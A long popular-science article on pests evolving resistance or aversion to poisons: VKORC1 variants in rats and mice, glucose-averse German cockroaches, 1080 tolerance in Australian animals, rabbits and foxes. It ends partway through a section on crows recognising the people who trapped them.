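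These variants probably arose independently of the poison, but poisoning has turned them from rare to common in rats and mice. Goulois and colleagues point out that people have a similar variety of changes in the same gene (they count 27), each very rare. Many patients take warfarin-like drugs to prevent blood clots, but their average age is about 70, so the drugs have little effect on who has children.

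Some variants seem too harmful to be useful. Goulois and colleagues used yeast to produce enzymes with changes at position 59, and three of these enzymes had less than 2 per cent of normal activity. An animal that recycled so little vitamin K should bleed easily even without poison. Yet researchers have found wild mice with two copies of such a variant. Either the enzymes work better in mice than in the yeast test, or the mice have some way to compensate.

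### A resistance gene from another species

Some European house mice got their resistance from a different species. A pest controller in Germany who was struggling to control mice in a bakery, even with bromadiolone, sent some to researchers at Rice University in Texas. Yong (2011) reports in *House mice picked up poison resistance gene by having sex* that both copies of their VKORC1 gene matched those of the Algerian mouse, which lives in North Africa, Spain, Portugal and southern France, but the rest of their genes showed that they were house mice.

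Song, Endepols and colleagues sequenced the gene in more than 100 mice from across Europe (*Adaptive introgressive hybridization with the Algerian mouse (Mus spretus) promoted the evolution*, 2011). All or part of the Algerian version appeared in over 80 per cent of house mice in areas where both species live, such as Spain, and in about a third of those in Germany, where there are no Algerian mice. The team did not find it in its samples from England, Scotland, Italy or Greece. The stretch of chromosome that came from the Algerian mouse was about 20.3 million DNA letters long.

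Feeding trials with house mice of German descent showed how much it helped:

| Poison | Ordinary house mice killed | House mice with the Algerian version killed |
|---|---|---|
| Coumatetralyl (first generation) | 84–100% | 20% |
| Bromadiolone | 85% | 9% |
| Difenacoum | 100% | 80% |

The two species separated at least 1.5 million years ago, and about half of their hybrid offspring are sterile. But some female hybrids can breed, and a few successful matings with house mice were enough to pass the gene on. Poisoning then gave its carriers a large advantage. In *"Adaptive" hybridization in mice* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne reports that the team dated the crossing to between 61 and 71 mouse generations earlier, or roughly 13 to 22 years. Yong gives a wider range of 5 to 32 years. By either estimate, the crossing happened well after people began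 using warfarin.

Algerian mice probably did not evolve this version in response to poison. Song suspects it helped them live on seeds, which contain little vitamin K. The gene has changed unusually fast in these mice, in a pattern that suggests natural selection, but the cause is still a guess. Other grain-eating rodents, such as the golden hamster, also tend to tolerate anticoagulants.

Coyne noted in 2011 that the borrowed stretch contained many genes, and that even after the feeding trials nobody had shown that VKORC1 alone was responsible for the resistance. *Study of the efficiency of anticoagulant rodenticides to control Mus musculus domesticus* (2016) largely settled the question. The researchers measured the enzyme's activity in mouse livers and also produced the Algerian version in yeast. The results agreed closely, with resistance factors from 1 to 120 depending on the poison,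 and they concluded that the four changes in the enzyme caused the resistance.

Coyne thinks such transfers are rare, because most hybrids between species are less fit than their parents. There are two other possible cases. *Investigation of anticoagulant rodenticide resistance induced by Vkorc1 mutations in rodents* reports the Y139C mutation in a second mouse species in Lebanon, where it might have come from house mice or arisen independently. In Brisbane, researchers found one Asian house rat with a variant common in Australian ship rats, and the two species can interbreed.

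### How common resistance is

Three recent surveys sequenced the gene in rodents that pest controllers and others had caught or found dead. The samples are not random, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the variants the surveys counted as resistant than for others. The table separates variants linked to resistance by tests on live animals of the same species from the main variants whose effect is uncertain.

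| Place and species | Animals tested | With a proven variant | Main uncertain variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US, house mice | 147 | 101 (69%) | W59L in 37 |
| Northeastern US, Norway rats | 143 | 0 | L128V in 3 |
| Northern Italy, house mice | 8 | 6 (75%) | F87L in 1 |
| Northern Italy, Norway rats | 24 | 9 (38%) | R61W in 4 |
| Northern Italy, ship rats | 35 | 0 | W59R in 10 |
| Mainland Australia, ship rats | 108 | 0 | Y25F in 58 |
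| Mainland Australia, Norway rats | 52 | 0 | none |

The American figures come from Yu, Toledo and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*. Between 2021 and 2025, they gathered samples from New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and rats from Washington, DC. Many mice came from the same building and were probably related. At one address in Trenton, for example, all 20 mice carried at least one variant. The 69 per cent is therefore a less precise estimate for the region than 147 unrelated mice would give. An earlier survey of 556 mice in 24 states found proven variants in 29 per cent, but it covered such different places that comparing the two figures can't show whether resistance has increased.

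People had used difethialone at 11 of the 13 mouse sites with known treatment histories. Y139C, the most common variant there, gives mice hardly any protection against that poison, so difethialone is unlikely to be the main reason the variant became common. Earlier use of weaker anticoagulants may explain this better.

Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rats had no gene variants proven to confer resistance. Rats are warier of bait than mice are and may eat less of it, which would weaken selection for resistance. American rats also descend from a limited number of European founders, which may not have carried the protective variants. The second reason may matter more, since European rats are wary too and many are resistant.

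In Italy, Reggiani and colleagues tested 67 rodents that pest controllers had collected in Emilia-Romagna in 2023. They counted 29, or 43 per cent, as having variants associated with resistance. Ten of these were ship rats with W59R, which protected Norway rats from Argentina in live tests but also greatly weakens the enzyme and may cause bleeding. Another four were Norway rats with R61W, which earlier research had linked to warfarin resistance only in ship rats. Without these 14 animals, the share falls to 22 per cent. Even this better-supported figure may reflect one local cluster, because all nine Norway rats with Y139F came from the province of Modena.

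The Australian result is the hardest to interpret. In *Detection of Vkorc1 single nucleotide polymorphisms indicates the presence of anticoagulant rodenticide*, Gorbould, Burnham and colleagues (2025) found the variant Y25F in 80 per cent of ship rats in Perth, 45 per cent in Sydney and 39 per cent in Melbourne, but in none of the ten from Brisbane. Researchers first identified Y25F on a Spanish farm where ship rats had survived intensive bromadiolone treatment. It has been tested only in the laboratory, on the enzyme itself, and later work suggested that in practice it would protect rats only against warfarin. If so, the second-generation poisons commonly used in Australia should have made it rarer than it is.

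Some older evidence of resistance in Australian ship rats comes from a 1970s feeding trial, in which ship rats from the Sydney area resisted warfarin but Norway rats did not. House mice in Perth seem to lack this resistance. Duncan, Koenders and colleagues found no resistance variants in mice from the city or from remote Browse Island (*Mus musculus populations in Western Australia lack VKORC1 mutations conferring resistance*, 2020).

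### Choosing a poison, and what it does to wildlife

Pest controllers often respond to resistance by switching to a stronger anticoagulant. RRAC advises choosing one according to the local variant. Bromadiolone is still suitable for Norway rats with the Welsh variant, Y139S. For those with L120Q or Y139C, RRAC recommends only brodifacoum, flocoumafen and difethialone. This requires testing the animals first and knowing their species. Pest controllers in the Australian survey had difficulty telling ship rats from Norway rats.

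Yu and colleagues recommend relying less on anticoagulants by alternating them with poisons that work differently, such as bromethalin and cholecalciferol, and by combining poison with traps, better sanitation and sealed entry points. The VKORC1 mutations that help mice survive anticoagulants don't help them escape traps or get through sealed entry points.

European and Italian rules also forbid leaving anticoagulant bait out permanently. Pest controllers may use it only in protected bait stations, and only until the population has been reduced.

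The rules exist partly because the stronger poisons harm other animals. Second-generation anticoagulants stay in an animal's body for a long time, so predators can build up a dangerous dose by eating several poisoned rodents. Of 186 wolves found dead in northern and central Italy between 2018 and 2022, 115 had anticoagulants in their livers. This shows that exposure was widespread, though not that the poison killed the wolves.

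In Australia, researchers have found lethal doses of these poisons in rodent-eating birds, including the tawny frogmouth and the boobook, a small owl. They have also detected them in powerful owls and Tasmanian wedge-tailed eagles, which do not feed mainly on rodents, and in frogs, reptiles and possums. Gorbould and colleagues argue that much of this exposure is unnecessary. They found no protective variants in Australian Norway rats, so the older, less persistent poisons should still work on these rats.

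Resistance can worsen the harm to wildlife even if people keep using the same poison. A resistant rat can keep eating bait that would have killed an ordinary one, and may carry more poison to the owl or fox that eats it.

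## Cockroaches that stopped eating sugar baits

The German cockroach lives only in buildings and other places people maintain. It can carry germs and is a potent source of the allergens that cause asthma. From the mid-1980s, people increasingly replaced insecticide sprays with poisoned baits, typically sweetened with corn syrup, a mixture of glucose and fructose. Within a few years, some cockroaches were refusing the baits. This aversion was innate, whereas rats usually refuse a familiar bait only after falling ill.

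The baits worked very well at first. Young cockroaches have to eat to grow and adults have to eat to reproduce (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024, *Glucose aversion*), so few could avoid a tasty bait for long. The baits that later failed contained hydramethylnon, a slow poison that did not deter cockroaches. In laboratory tests, males ate more than 20 times the lethal dose.

Cockroaches also eat one another's droppings, which spreads the poison further. Silverman and Bieman, in *Issues Affecting the Performance of Cockroach Baits*, describe trapping cockroaches in an infested apartment, marking the wings of about 700 adults, feeding them hydramethylnon bait and releasing them. Over the next 14 days, they collected dead and sick cockroaches. Among the unmarked ones, 70 per cent of the adults and 75 per cent of the young contained the poison.

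### Tracing the failure to glucose

In 1983, Silverman and Bieman's bait cut cockroach numbers by more than 90 per cent at two sites in Florida. By 1988, after repeated treatment, numbers were rising by up to 39 per cent despite the bait.

Silverman explains in *German cockroach bait aversion* how researchers found the cause. The bait still killed laboratory cockroaches, so there was no manufacturing fault. Cockroaches from a Florida population known as T-164 survived because they did not eat the bait. They had no physiological resistance to hydramethylnon, since the dose that killed half of them was the same as for ordinary cockroaches.

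The researchers then removed the ingredients one at a time. The T-164 cockroaches did not object to the poison, the oatmeal, the binders or the preservatives, which left the corn syrup. When they tested its two sugars separately, the researchers found that fructose encouraged both ordinary and T-164 cockroaches to eat, while glucose encouraged the ordinary ones but put the T-164 cockroaches off.

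They might still have learned this from a sublethal dose, as rats do. To test this, Silverman and Bieman fed single male cockroaches a tiny amount of poisoned bait. Five hours later they offered each male the same bait or a very different one, with or without poison. Males that had learned to avoid the poison or the food should have eaten less of whatever contained it, but the researchers found no difference in any of the three strains. The experiment used only ten males for each bait and a single five-hour interval, so it couldn't rule out learning altogether.

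Breeding experiments gave stronger evidence. In 1993, Silverman and Bieman reported that the refusal, called glucose aversion, was inherited, probably through a single major gene. When researchers crossed averse cockroaches with ordinary ones, all the offspring refused glucose. When those offspring bred with each other, about three-quarters of their young refused it. A single dominant gene produces this ratio, unlike a learned habit. Injected glucose did not harm averse cockroaches, so they were not refusing it because it made them ill.

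Cockroaches with two copies of the gene are about ten times as sensitive to glucose as those with one, but a single copy is enough to make a cockroach refuse high concentrations. This would have helped the trait spread while it was still rare. Coby Schal, one of the researchers, told CBS News (*Cockroaches evolved to avoid sweetened poison*) that the bait may have become useless in only about five years, or 25 cockroach generations.

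The same thing happened elsewhere. In *Behavioral resistance of field-collected German cockroaches*, Silverman and Ross (1994) tested populations from places as far apart as Florida and South Korea. Those from places where the bait had been used avoided it, while those that had never encountered it ate it and died. Selection experiments on several of the susceptible strains suggested that they could become averse too, so the gene may have been present at low levels before anyone used the bait. Silverman and Ross speculated that it first helped the cockroaches' ancestors avoid toxic plant chemicals that contain glucose.

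### How glucose came to taste bitter

Insects taste food with tiny hairs on their mouthparts, each with a pore at the tip and nerve cells inside. *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior* (Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal, 2013) examined the hairs on the paraglossae, the last mouthparts to taste food before a cockroach swallows it. The study compared ordinary laboratory cockroaches with a glucose-averse strain that had been crossed with the ordinary strain for eight generations, which reduced the other genetic differences between the two.

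The team touched the tip of a hair with a glass tube containing a test solution and recorded the electrical impulses inside the hair. They sorted the impulses by size and duration to distinguish four nerve cells. In ordinary cockroaches, one cell responded to glucose and fructose but not to caffeine, which cockroaches reject, while another responded only to caffeine. The other two responded to all three substances.

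In averse cockroaches, fructose and caffeine had their usual effects, but glucose excited the caffeine cell as well as the sugar cell. More glucose made the caffeine cell respond more strongly. Glucose also weakened the sugar cell's response to fructose, as caffeine did, whereas in ordinary cockroaches it strengthened that response.

The cockroaches' drinking behaviour matched the recordings. In one set of feeding tests, the team removed the other taste organs from each cockroach's mouth and offered it a drop of solution. Adding glucose to fructose made ordinary cockroaches more willing to drink and averse ones less willing. The averse cockroaches' nerves and behaviour respond to glucose much as they do to a bitter substance, though nobody knows what a cockroach experiences.

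The researchers also tested 19 populations collected in 2009 and 2010, mostly from Puerto Rico, North Carolina and Russia. Seven included averse cockroaches, which made up between 0.5 per cent (in a Moscow population) and 30 per cent (in one from Puerto Rico). Recordings from two of the seven showed the same change in the caffeine cell.

The exact mutation is unknown. It may have altered a receptor (a protein that detects particular chemicals) on the bitter-sensing cell so that it now detects glucose, or it may cause that cell to make a receptor that normally belongs on the sugar cell. A chemical relative of glucose excites the bitter cell in averse cockroaches but neither cell in ordinary ones. A normal sugar receptor in the wrong cell shouldn't respond to this chemical, so the evidence tentatively favours an altered receptor. German cockroaches have about 545 working genes for taste receptors,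 the most known in any insect, and most of these receptors probably detect bitter substances, so a mutation could have arisen in many different places.

Cockroaches evolved an aversion to glucose without any of them having to discover that the bait was poisoned. Manufacturers chose glucose because most cockroaches liked it, so the bait killed those and spared the few that did not. The survivors' young inherited this aversion and could avoid the bait the first time they met it, without having been ill or having watched another cockroach die.

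### Food and mating costs

Glucose-averse cockroaches refuse glucose even when it is harmless, which is a disadvantage where there is little else to eat. In *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017) raised young cockroaches on rodent food with or without added sugar. Averse young given only food with 20 per cent glucose took longer to mature than averse young on the other foods. They were also less likely to survive than ordinary young on food without added glucose.

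The team also set up 48 caged populations, each with ten averse and ten ordinary adults, and gave them no poison. If the two kinds had done equally well and mated at random, a quarter of their descendants would have lacked the aversion gene and accepted glucose. After six months, more than a quarter accepted glucose in the cages with only glucose-rich food. After a year, more than a quarter did on all four diets, including two without added glucose.

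Without glucose bait, then, the aversion should gradually become rarer. But the two strains came from different Florida cities and had spent decades apart, so other inherited differences may explain part of the result. The gene could also persist in hybrids, which carry only one copy. In *Diet specialization in an extreme omnivore*, Shik, Schal and Silverman (2014) found that hybrids got more nutrients from glucose-based food than fully averse cockroaches did, although they still ate less and survived less well than ordinary ones. Shik and colleagues suggest that hybrids may act as a reservoir for the gene, which would help explain why aversion spreads so quickly once people put out bait.

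Aversion also interferes with mating. A courting male raises his wings and offers the female a sugary secretion from glands on his back. She climbs on to feed, and he needs her to stay long enough for him to grasp her genitals with his own. The secretion contains little glucose, but it contains maltose, which the female's saliva quickly breaks down into glucose.

Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) timed these encounters in *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*. In successful matings, ordinary females fed for about six or seven seconds at a time, while averse females usually stopped after less than four. About half of the averse females mated when paired with ordinary males, compared with more than 70 per cent of ordinary females. When the researchers added fructose to the males' secretion, averse females fed for longer and mated more often,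 which confirmed that taste was the problem.

Males from the averse strain have partly overcome this problem. In *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023) found that the males' secretion contained more maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down more slowly. The males also began copulating sooner, before the female could leave. More than 60 per cent of averse females paired with these males mated.

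By then, the strain had spent about 150 generations in the laboratory, where researchers regularly exposed it to glucose bait. When they interbred the two strains, the males' new traits were inherited separately from the aversion gene. The traits had probably evolved separately too, because males that could mate with averse females had more offspring. Researchers don't yet know whether cockroaches in people's homes have changed in the same way.

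### New baits and new defences

Once manufacturers knew the cause, they could make the bait work again by removing the glucose. Silverman and Ross found that bait made with fructose instead killed significantly more cockroaches. By 1996, researchers had exposed several strains to the new baits over successive generations, and no further aversion had developed.

Another option was to change the poison. In *Effect of fipronil on bait formulation-based aversion in the German cockroach*, Silverman and Liang (1999) gave T-164 cockroaches glucose baits with three different poisons. The baits with hydramethylnon or chlorpyrifos killed few cockroaches, but the fipronil bait killed 60 per cent, perhaps because a small taste was enough to kill.

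Replacing glucose with a more complex sugar is less reliable. Glucose-averse cockroaches begin to drink sucrose or maltose normally, but their saliva releases glucose from these sugars and they stop within seconds. They may then swallow too little poison to die. Wada-Katsumata and Schal warn that such small doses could favour cockroaches with physiological resistance to the poison.

The same reaction protects the young from poisoned droppings. In experiments that Wada-Katsumata and Schal describe, females ate bait sweetened with one of four sugars, and young cockroaches then had access to their droppings. Ordinary young ate the droppings, and many died. Averse young refused the droppings if the bait had contained glucose, sucrose or maltose, but ate them and died in large numbers if it had contained fructose.

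In 2004, researchers reported a cockroach strain from Cincinnati that avoided fructose as well as glucose, maltose and sucrose, along with several commercial baits. Saliva can't explain the aversion to fructose, because fructose contains no glucose to release. Researchers have not yet identified the mechanism that does. Other cockroaches avoided the poison itself. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, aversion to chlorpyrifos reduced the effectiveness of baits containing it much more than physiological resistance did.

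Learning can also extend the inherited aversion. Cockroaches normally prefer the smell of chocolate to vanilla, but glucose-averse cockroaches that encountered chocolate with glucose soon began to avoid the chocolate smell and still avoided it three days later. They might therefore avoid a glucose-free bait that smelled like an older bait containing glucose.

The new baits seem to have overcome most glucose aversion. Schal said in 2013 that averse cockroaches readily ate most baits then on sale, and that people whose bait failed were probably using it incorrectly. Manufacturers keep their ingredients secret, so it is hard to check what has changed. Schal told *Science News* that the public doesn't know whether some baits still contain glucose ("How roaches developed disgust at first bite").

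Physiological resistance is now a broader problem. Wada-Katsumata and Schal report that German cockroaches as a species have evolved resistance to more than 40 insecticides, usually within a few years of each going on sale, though no single population resists them all. In a 2022 study, researchers tested five commercial baits on five populations from California and found that gel baits, which people had used heavily there, worked less well than expected.

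Some cockroach populations have both glucose aversion and resistance to the poison. Silverman found that killing half the cockroaches from PR712, a Puerto Rican population that included glucose-averse cockroaches, took about 30 times the usual dose of hydramethylnon. Removing the glucose from the bait would get more of them to eat it, but many might then survive the poison.

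## Tolerance and avoidance of the poison 1080 in Australia

Cockroaches may have inherited their aversion to glucose from ancestors that lived among toxic plants. The connection between plant poisons and pest control is much clearer in Australia, where people have used sodium fluoroacetate, or 1080, against rabbits since the early 1950s and now also use it against foxes, wild dogs, feral cats and feral pigs. Some Australian plants make the same poison, and native animals that evolved among them can survive many times the dose that would kill a fox, a tolerance that rabbits and foxes lacked when they arrived.

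### A poison that plants also make

Chemists first made fluoroacetate in 1896, but nobody knew that it occurred in nature until 1944, when researchers isolated it from an African plant. Twigg and King (1991), in *The impact of fluoroacetate-bearing vegetation on native Australian fauna*, count 35 Australian plant species that produce it, 33 of which grow only in the south-west corner of Western Australia. The dried leaves of one species, heart-leaf poison, can contain 2,600 milligrams of fluoroacetate per kilogram, and its seeds more than 6,500.

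Fluoroacetate becomes harmful only after the body processes it. Cells get most of their energy from a series of chemical reactions called the Krebs cycle. Fluoroacetate closely resembles acetate, which feeds the cycle, so cells process it like acetate and turn it into fluorocitrate, which blocks the enzyme that normally processes citrate. Citrate builds up, the cells run short of energy and the organs fail. Mammals and birds usually show symptoms within 30 minutes to three hours, and most deaths occur within two days.

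The usual measure of tolerance is the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half the animals that receive it. The table gives Twigg and King's approximate figures, in milligrams of 1080 per kilogram of body weight, for animals from inside and outside the range of the poison plants. Where the table lists two species together, they are close relatives.

| Animal | From areas with poison plants | From areas without them |
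|---|---|---|
| Brushtail possum | 125 | 0.75 |
| Brush-tailed bettong / Tasmanian bettong | 100 | 1.0 |
| Western grey kangaroo / eastern grey kangaroo | 40 | 2.0 |
| Southern brown bandicoot | 20 | 7 |
| Western quoll / eastern quoll | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Shingleback skink | over 800 | 214 |

Among introduced animals, the figure is about 0.4 for cats, 0.15 for foxes and 0.11 for wild dogs. For rabbits, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 in tests from the 1970s and early 1980s.

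Plant-eaters generally evolved the most tolerance and predators the least, though some predators were exposed to the poison through their prey. The red-tailed phascogale, a small marsupial with a median lethal dose of 17.5, probably owes its tolerance to eating insects that feed on poison plants. Skinks tolerate a lot of 1080 even where no poison plants grow, because their slow metabolism gives them more time to break it down.

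These differences let people in Western Australia poison foxes with less risk to native wildlife. Small animals may still be in danger, so *Sensitivity of some Australian animals to sodium fluoroacetate* (2003) calls for more tests on them. A typical fox bait contains 3 milligrams of 1080, and about 0.9 milligrams would have an even chance of killing a 50-gram marsupial as tolerant as the phascogale.

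Researchers don't fully understand how the tolerance works. The liver can break down fluoroacetate, but in laboratory tests, liver extracts from tolerant and sensitive possums did this at similar rates. The extracts also converted it to fluorocitrate to a similar extent, and their enzymes were about equally vulnerable. Twigg and King suggested that fluorocitrate might interfere less with the movement of citrate inside tolerant animals' cells, but nobody had tested this in Australian species.

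The tolerance seems to do the animals little harm. Several populations have kept it for 6,000 to 10,000 years after losing contact with the plants. Banded hare-wallabies isolated on islands for about 9,500 years still have a median lethal dose of around 125. By contrast, some of the VKORC1 mutations that protect rats from anticoagulants also increase their need for vitamin K.

### Rabbits after decades of baiting

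In *Evidence of pesticide resistance in medium-sized mammalian pests*, Twigg, Martin and Lowe (2002) investigated whether rabbits had become more tolerant of 1080 since the 1970s. In 2000, they trapped rabbits from four areas of Western Australia with different histories of 1080 use. One was Mt Barker, where earlier researchers had found a median lethal dose of 0.46. They injected groups of rabbits with measured doses and watched them for ten days. They also laid poisoned oats on farms and counted rabbits by spotlight before and after, adjusting for changes at unpoisoned sites.

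| Population, from most to least past baiting | Median lethal dose (mg/kg) | Deaths at 0.456 mg/kg | Average fall in numbers after baiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalyup | 1.019 | 0 of 7 | 51.2% |
| Chapman Valley | 0.820 | 0 of 7 | 65.2% |
| Mt Barker | 0.744 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| Boxwood Hill | 0.584 | 2 of 8 | 76.5% |

Based on earlier tests, a dose of 0.456 milligrams per kilogram should have killed about half the rabbits, but it killed none of the 24 from the three most heavily baited areas. The increase in tolerance at Boxwood Hill, the least baited area, was not statistically significant.

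The earlier researchers gave rabbits the poison by mouth rather than by injection, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. Where other studies have found that the method matters, injection made 1080 look slightly more toxic, which would have hidden an increase in tolerance. Native poison plants are also an unlikely cause, because rabbits mostly graze on pasture and an earlier study found no difference in sensitivity between rabbits from places with and without the plants.

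The farm results are harder to interpret. Bait shyness, neophobia, or the fresh grass that grew at Dalyup after summer rain could have reduced the kill. Twigg and colleagues doubted that the grass mattered much, because all the sites in that region had some. They ran only two or three trials in each place, and the results varied widely. Avoidance may well have contributed, but it can't explain why rabbits survived an injection of 1080.

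The rabbits most likely inherited their tolerance, which was highest where people had used the most 1080. Laboratory selection has also made rats more tolerant, and made house flies seven times as tolerant in 25 generations. The injections do not prove that the rabbits' tolerance was inherited, however, since the team did not breed them or identify a gene.

A single poisoned oat contained about 4.5 milligrams of 1080, theoretically enough to kill even the largest and most tolerant rabbits, so slightly more tolerance should not have saved a rabbit that ate one. But rain can wash the poison out, and some rabbits remove the husk, which carries about 80 per cent of it. Without its husk, an oat would contain only about 0.9 milligrams, a dose of 0.6 milligrams per kilogram for a 1.5-kilogram rabbit. In the 1970s, a dose of 0.637 milligrams per kilogram killed four of five rabbits from Mt Barker,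 whereas in 2000 a dose of 0.628 killed none of the seven from Dalyup. A small increase in tolerance could therefore save a rabbit that ate a weakened oat.

To counter this, Twigg and colleagues suggested alternating these oats with the older bait, in which every grain contains a little poison, and occasionally using the anticoagulant pindone. They warned that adding more 1080 could endanger other animals.

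### Why the older tolerance is so much greater

The most tolerant rabbits could survive roughly twice as much 1080 as rabbits in the 1970s. Possums from areas with poison plants can survive more than 150 times as much 1080 as other possums can. The possums' ancestors had thousands of years to evolve this tolerance, while rabbits had faced 1080 for only about 50 years.

How animals encountered the poison probably mattered too. A native animal could take in a small dose by eating a few leaves, so even slightly greater tolerance might help it survive or breed. Twigg and King suspect that damage to fertility was important, especially for shingleback skinks. A 350-gram skink eating only a highly toxic plant would take in about 37 milligrams of fluoroacetate a day. That is much too little to kill it, but doses far below the lethal one can reduce a male's testosterone. Natural selection could therefore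 increase tolerance gradually even if the plants killed few animals.

Pest controllers try to put a lethal dose of 1080 in every bait. If they succeed, slightly more tolerant rabbits die along with the others, so selection does little to increase tolerance. Animals that are already very tolerant survive the first campaign without having to learn or evolve anything new. In Western Australia, these are mostly native species that people want to protect.

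### How foxes could become resistant

Nobody has shown that foxes have become more tolerant of 1080. Twigg (2014) reported in *1080-baits for fox control* that the only assessment of their sensitivity was done in the late 1980s, on 11 foxes. Twigg thought their sensitivity had probably changed since then. Allsop and colleagues expected tolerance to develop more slowly in foxes than in rabbits, because foxes have fewer opportunities to breed.

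A 6-kilogram fox has an even chance of dying from about 0.9 milligrams of 1080. If foxes doubled their tolerance, that dose would rise to 1.8 milligrams, so a fresh 3-milligram bait should still kill most of them. Changes in behaviour could be a bigger problem for baiting than increased tolerance.

Baiting tends to kill bold, exploratory foxes and leave warier ones to breed, so an inborn tendency to avoid bait could become more common. Allsop and colleagues note that baiting works better on fox populations that have not encountered it before. This fits their explanation, but those populations may also contain many young foxes, which are more willing to take bait. Cameras have recorded foxes passing baits several times without taking them, although the cameras may have helped deter them. In one trial, 30 per cent of 33 baits with cameras were still there after 45 days, compared with 16 per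 cent of 401 without.

Foxes could also learn to avoid bait after surviving a weak dose. Allsop and colleagues see sublethal doses as the main cause of resistance, since the survivors may be unusually tolerant as well as bait-shy. Much of the evidence for this comes from possums in New Zealand. Stronger baits would not prevent selection for inborn avoidance, because a fox that never touches bait survives no matter how strong the bait is.

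Baiting can also give poor results simply because other animals take the baits before foxes find them. Dundas, Adams and Fleming (2014), in *First in, first served*, studied which animals took fox baits in south-west Western Australia, where baiting had continued for 15 to 17 years. Manning (2014), in *Native species may be hindering fox control efforts*, reports that animals other than foxes, mostly native, took 99 per cent of the baits monitored by camera. These included quokkas, which are small wallabies. Mainland quokkas have a median lethal dose of about 40 milligrams per kilogram, so a 3-kilogram quokka would need to eat about 40 fox baits in a short time to reach it. This tolerance protects quokkas while allowing them to remove baits meant for foxes.

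Thomas, Lawson and colleagues (2015) report in *Lethal 1080 baiting continues to reduce European Red Fox (Vulpes vulpes) abundance* that baiting was still reducing fox numbers in south-west Western Australia after more than 25 years. Results vary between programmes, however, and Allsop and colleagues cite reductions of 31 to 97 per cent.

### Baits that lose their strength

Baits kept on a shelf can retain 97 per cent of their 1080 for six months, but within a week in the ground, water and microbes can make them too weak to kill. Across much of eastern Australia, people must bury fox baits to protect other animals, but burial worsens the loss of 1080, especially below 10 centimetres. Foxes are also less likely to take buried meat than meat on the surface.

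Foxes carry baits away and bury them to eat later. They usually dig the baits up soon afterwards, but sometimes leave them for months. By then, a bait may still be appetising but contain too little 1080 to kill a fox.

Allsop and colleagues recommend replacing buried baits at least every seven days, collecting uneaten ones and not baiting before heavy rain. Where burial is not required, people can cover baits lightly with leaves or put them under logs. Prebaiting helps with rats and rabbits but can reduce foxes' uptake of poisoned bait because foxes store food. Baiting in late summer and autumn may reach more young foxes, which are leaving their parents then and are less wary than adults.

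Even a fresh fox bait may be too weak to kill other animals. The three milligrams of 1080 in a bait give a 7.5-kilogram cat only a 50 percent chance of dying, so a large feral cat could survive and learn to avoid the bait.

Managers can also change the bait or the poison. In two Western Australian reserves, foxes took more bait after managers replaced dried meat baits with manufactured ones. Since 2016, managers in some states have been able to use PAPP, a poison with an antidote, against foxes and wild dogs. Some farming districts combine baiting with organised fox shoots.

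### Whether wild dogs detect the poison

More recent research has examined whether animals reject bait because they can smell the 1080. Elsworth, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability of sodium fluoroacetate (1080) in wild dog baits*, trained a springer spaniel to find the poison. At first, the dog chose paper treated with only the blue dye that manufacturers add to 1080 as often as paper treated with both dye and poison. After further training, it found the poison in all 13 tests. With actual baits, it found the poison in seven of eight tests of one manufactured bait, but in only one of eight with fresh meat and none of five with dried meat.

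The team also set out pairs of dried meat baits, one poisoned and one harmless, in front of cameras at two remote sites in Western Australia. People had baited one site for about 40 years but had not controlled wild dogs at the other for at least eight years. Wild dogs took 12 harmless baits and eight poisoned ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dogs had not been trained to detect 1080, so its smell probably does not explain why they left so many baits.

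Their experience of baiting may not explain it either. Dogs took six of 450 baits at the long-baited site and 14 of 450 at the other, but the cameras also recorded dogs about twice as often at the other site. The dogs therefore took roughly one bait for every 15 sightings at the long-baited site and one for every 13 at the other. With only one site of each kind and so few baits taken, the study could have missed an effect of past baiting. An earlier study in the same region suggests that experience does matter. Wild dogs took only four of the 337 baits whose fate was known, and the dogs that took them were all young and had probably not encountered bait before.

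## Crows that recognise trappers, avoid cages and still eat slow poison

Crows and their relatives, the corvids, can learn to recognise a person who has trapped them, and other crows can learn to recognise that person too. Adult crows also seem to enter cage traps less often than young ones. Yet by reported counts, people on the coast of Kenya have poisoned more than 200,000 house crows since 2024.

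### Recognising a dangerous face

While catching crows for research, the wildlife ecologist John Marzluff of the University of Washington noticed that other crows nearby were watching. In 2006, he began to test whether crows would later recognise a trapper. Science World's *Angry Birds* describes how his team put out bait on the Seattle campus, launched a net over the crows, banded their legs and released them. Whoever handled the seven captured crows wore a caveman mask.

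Different people could wear the mask later, so researchers could test whether crows responded to the face alone. Marzluff, Walls and colleagues (2010), in *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows*, report catching between 7 and 15 crows at each of five sites, the campus and four others around Seattle. Few crows reacted to the masks before the trapping. Afterwards, crows gathered to mob the person in the trapping mask and scolded them with the harsh calls they direct at predators. The wearer's size, age, sex and way of walking made no difference. Few crows scolded the trappers when they wore no mask.

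The team used a different trapping mask at each site and also tested each mask at the other sites, to rule out the possibility that some masks simply bothered crows more than others. Crows scolded a mask more at the site where trappers had worn it. When a person in the trapping mask and another in a neutral mask appeared together, the crows typically followed and scolded the person in the trapping mask. They still recognised that mask after 2.7 years.

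Cornell, Marzluff and Pecoraro (2012), in *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows*, examined how uncaught crows came to recognise the trappers' mask. Some scolded it immediately after the trapping. They had probably joined the mob around the net, so they could have learned by watching the capture. Others scolded it later, when they were alone, which suggests that they had learned from other crows' scolding. Young crows whose parents scolded the mask also came to scold it on their own.

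At one site, scolding became twice as common over five years and spread at least 1.2 kilometres. Crows that had experienced trapping distinguished the trapping mask from neutral ones better than crows that had not, so learning from other crows was safer but less accurate.

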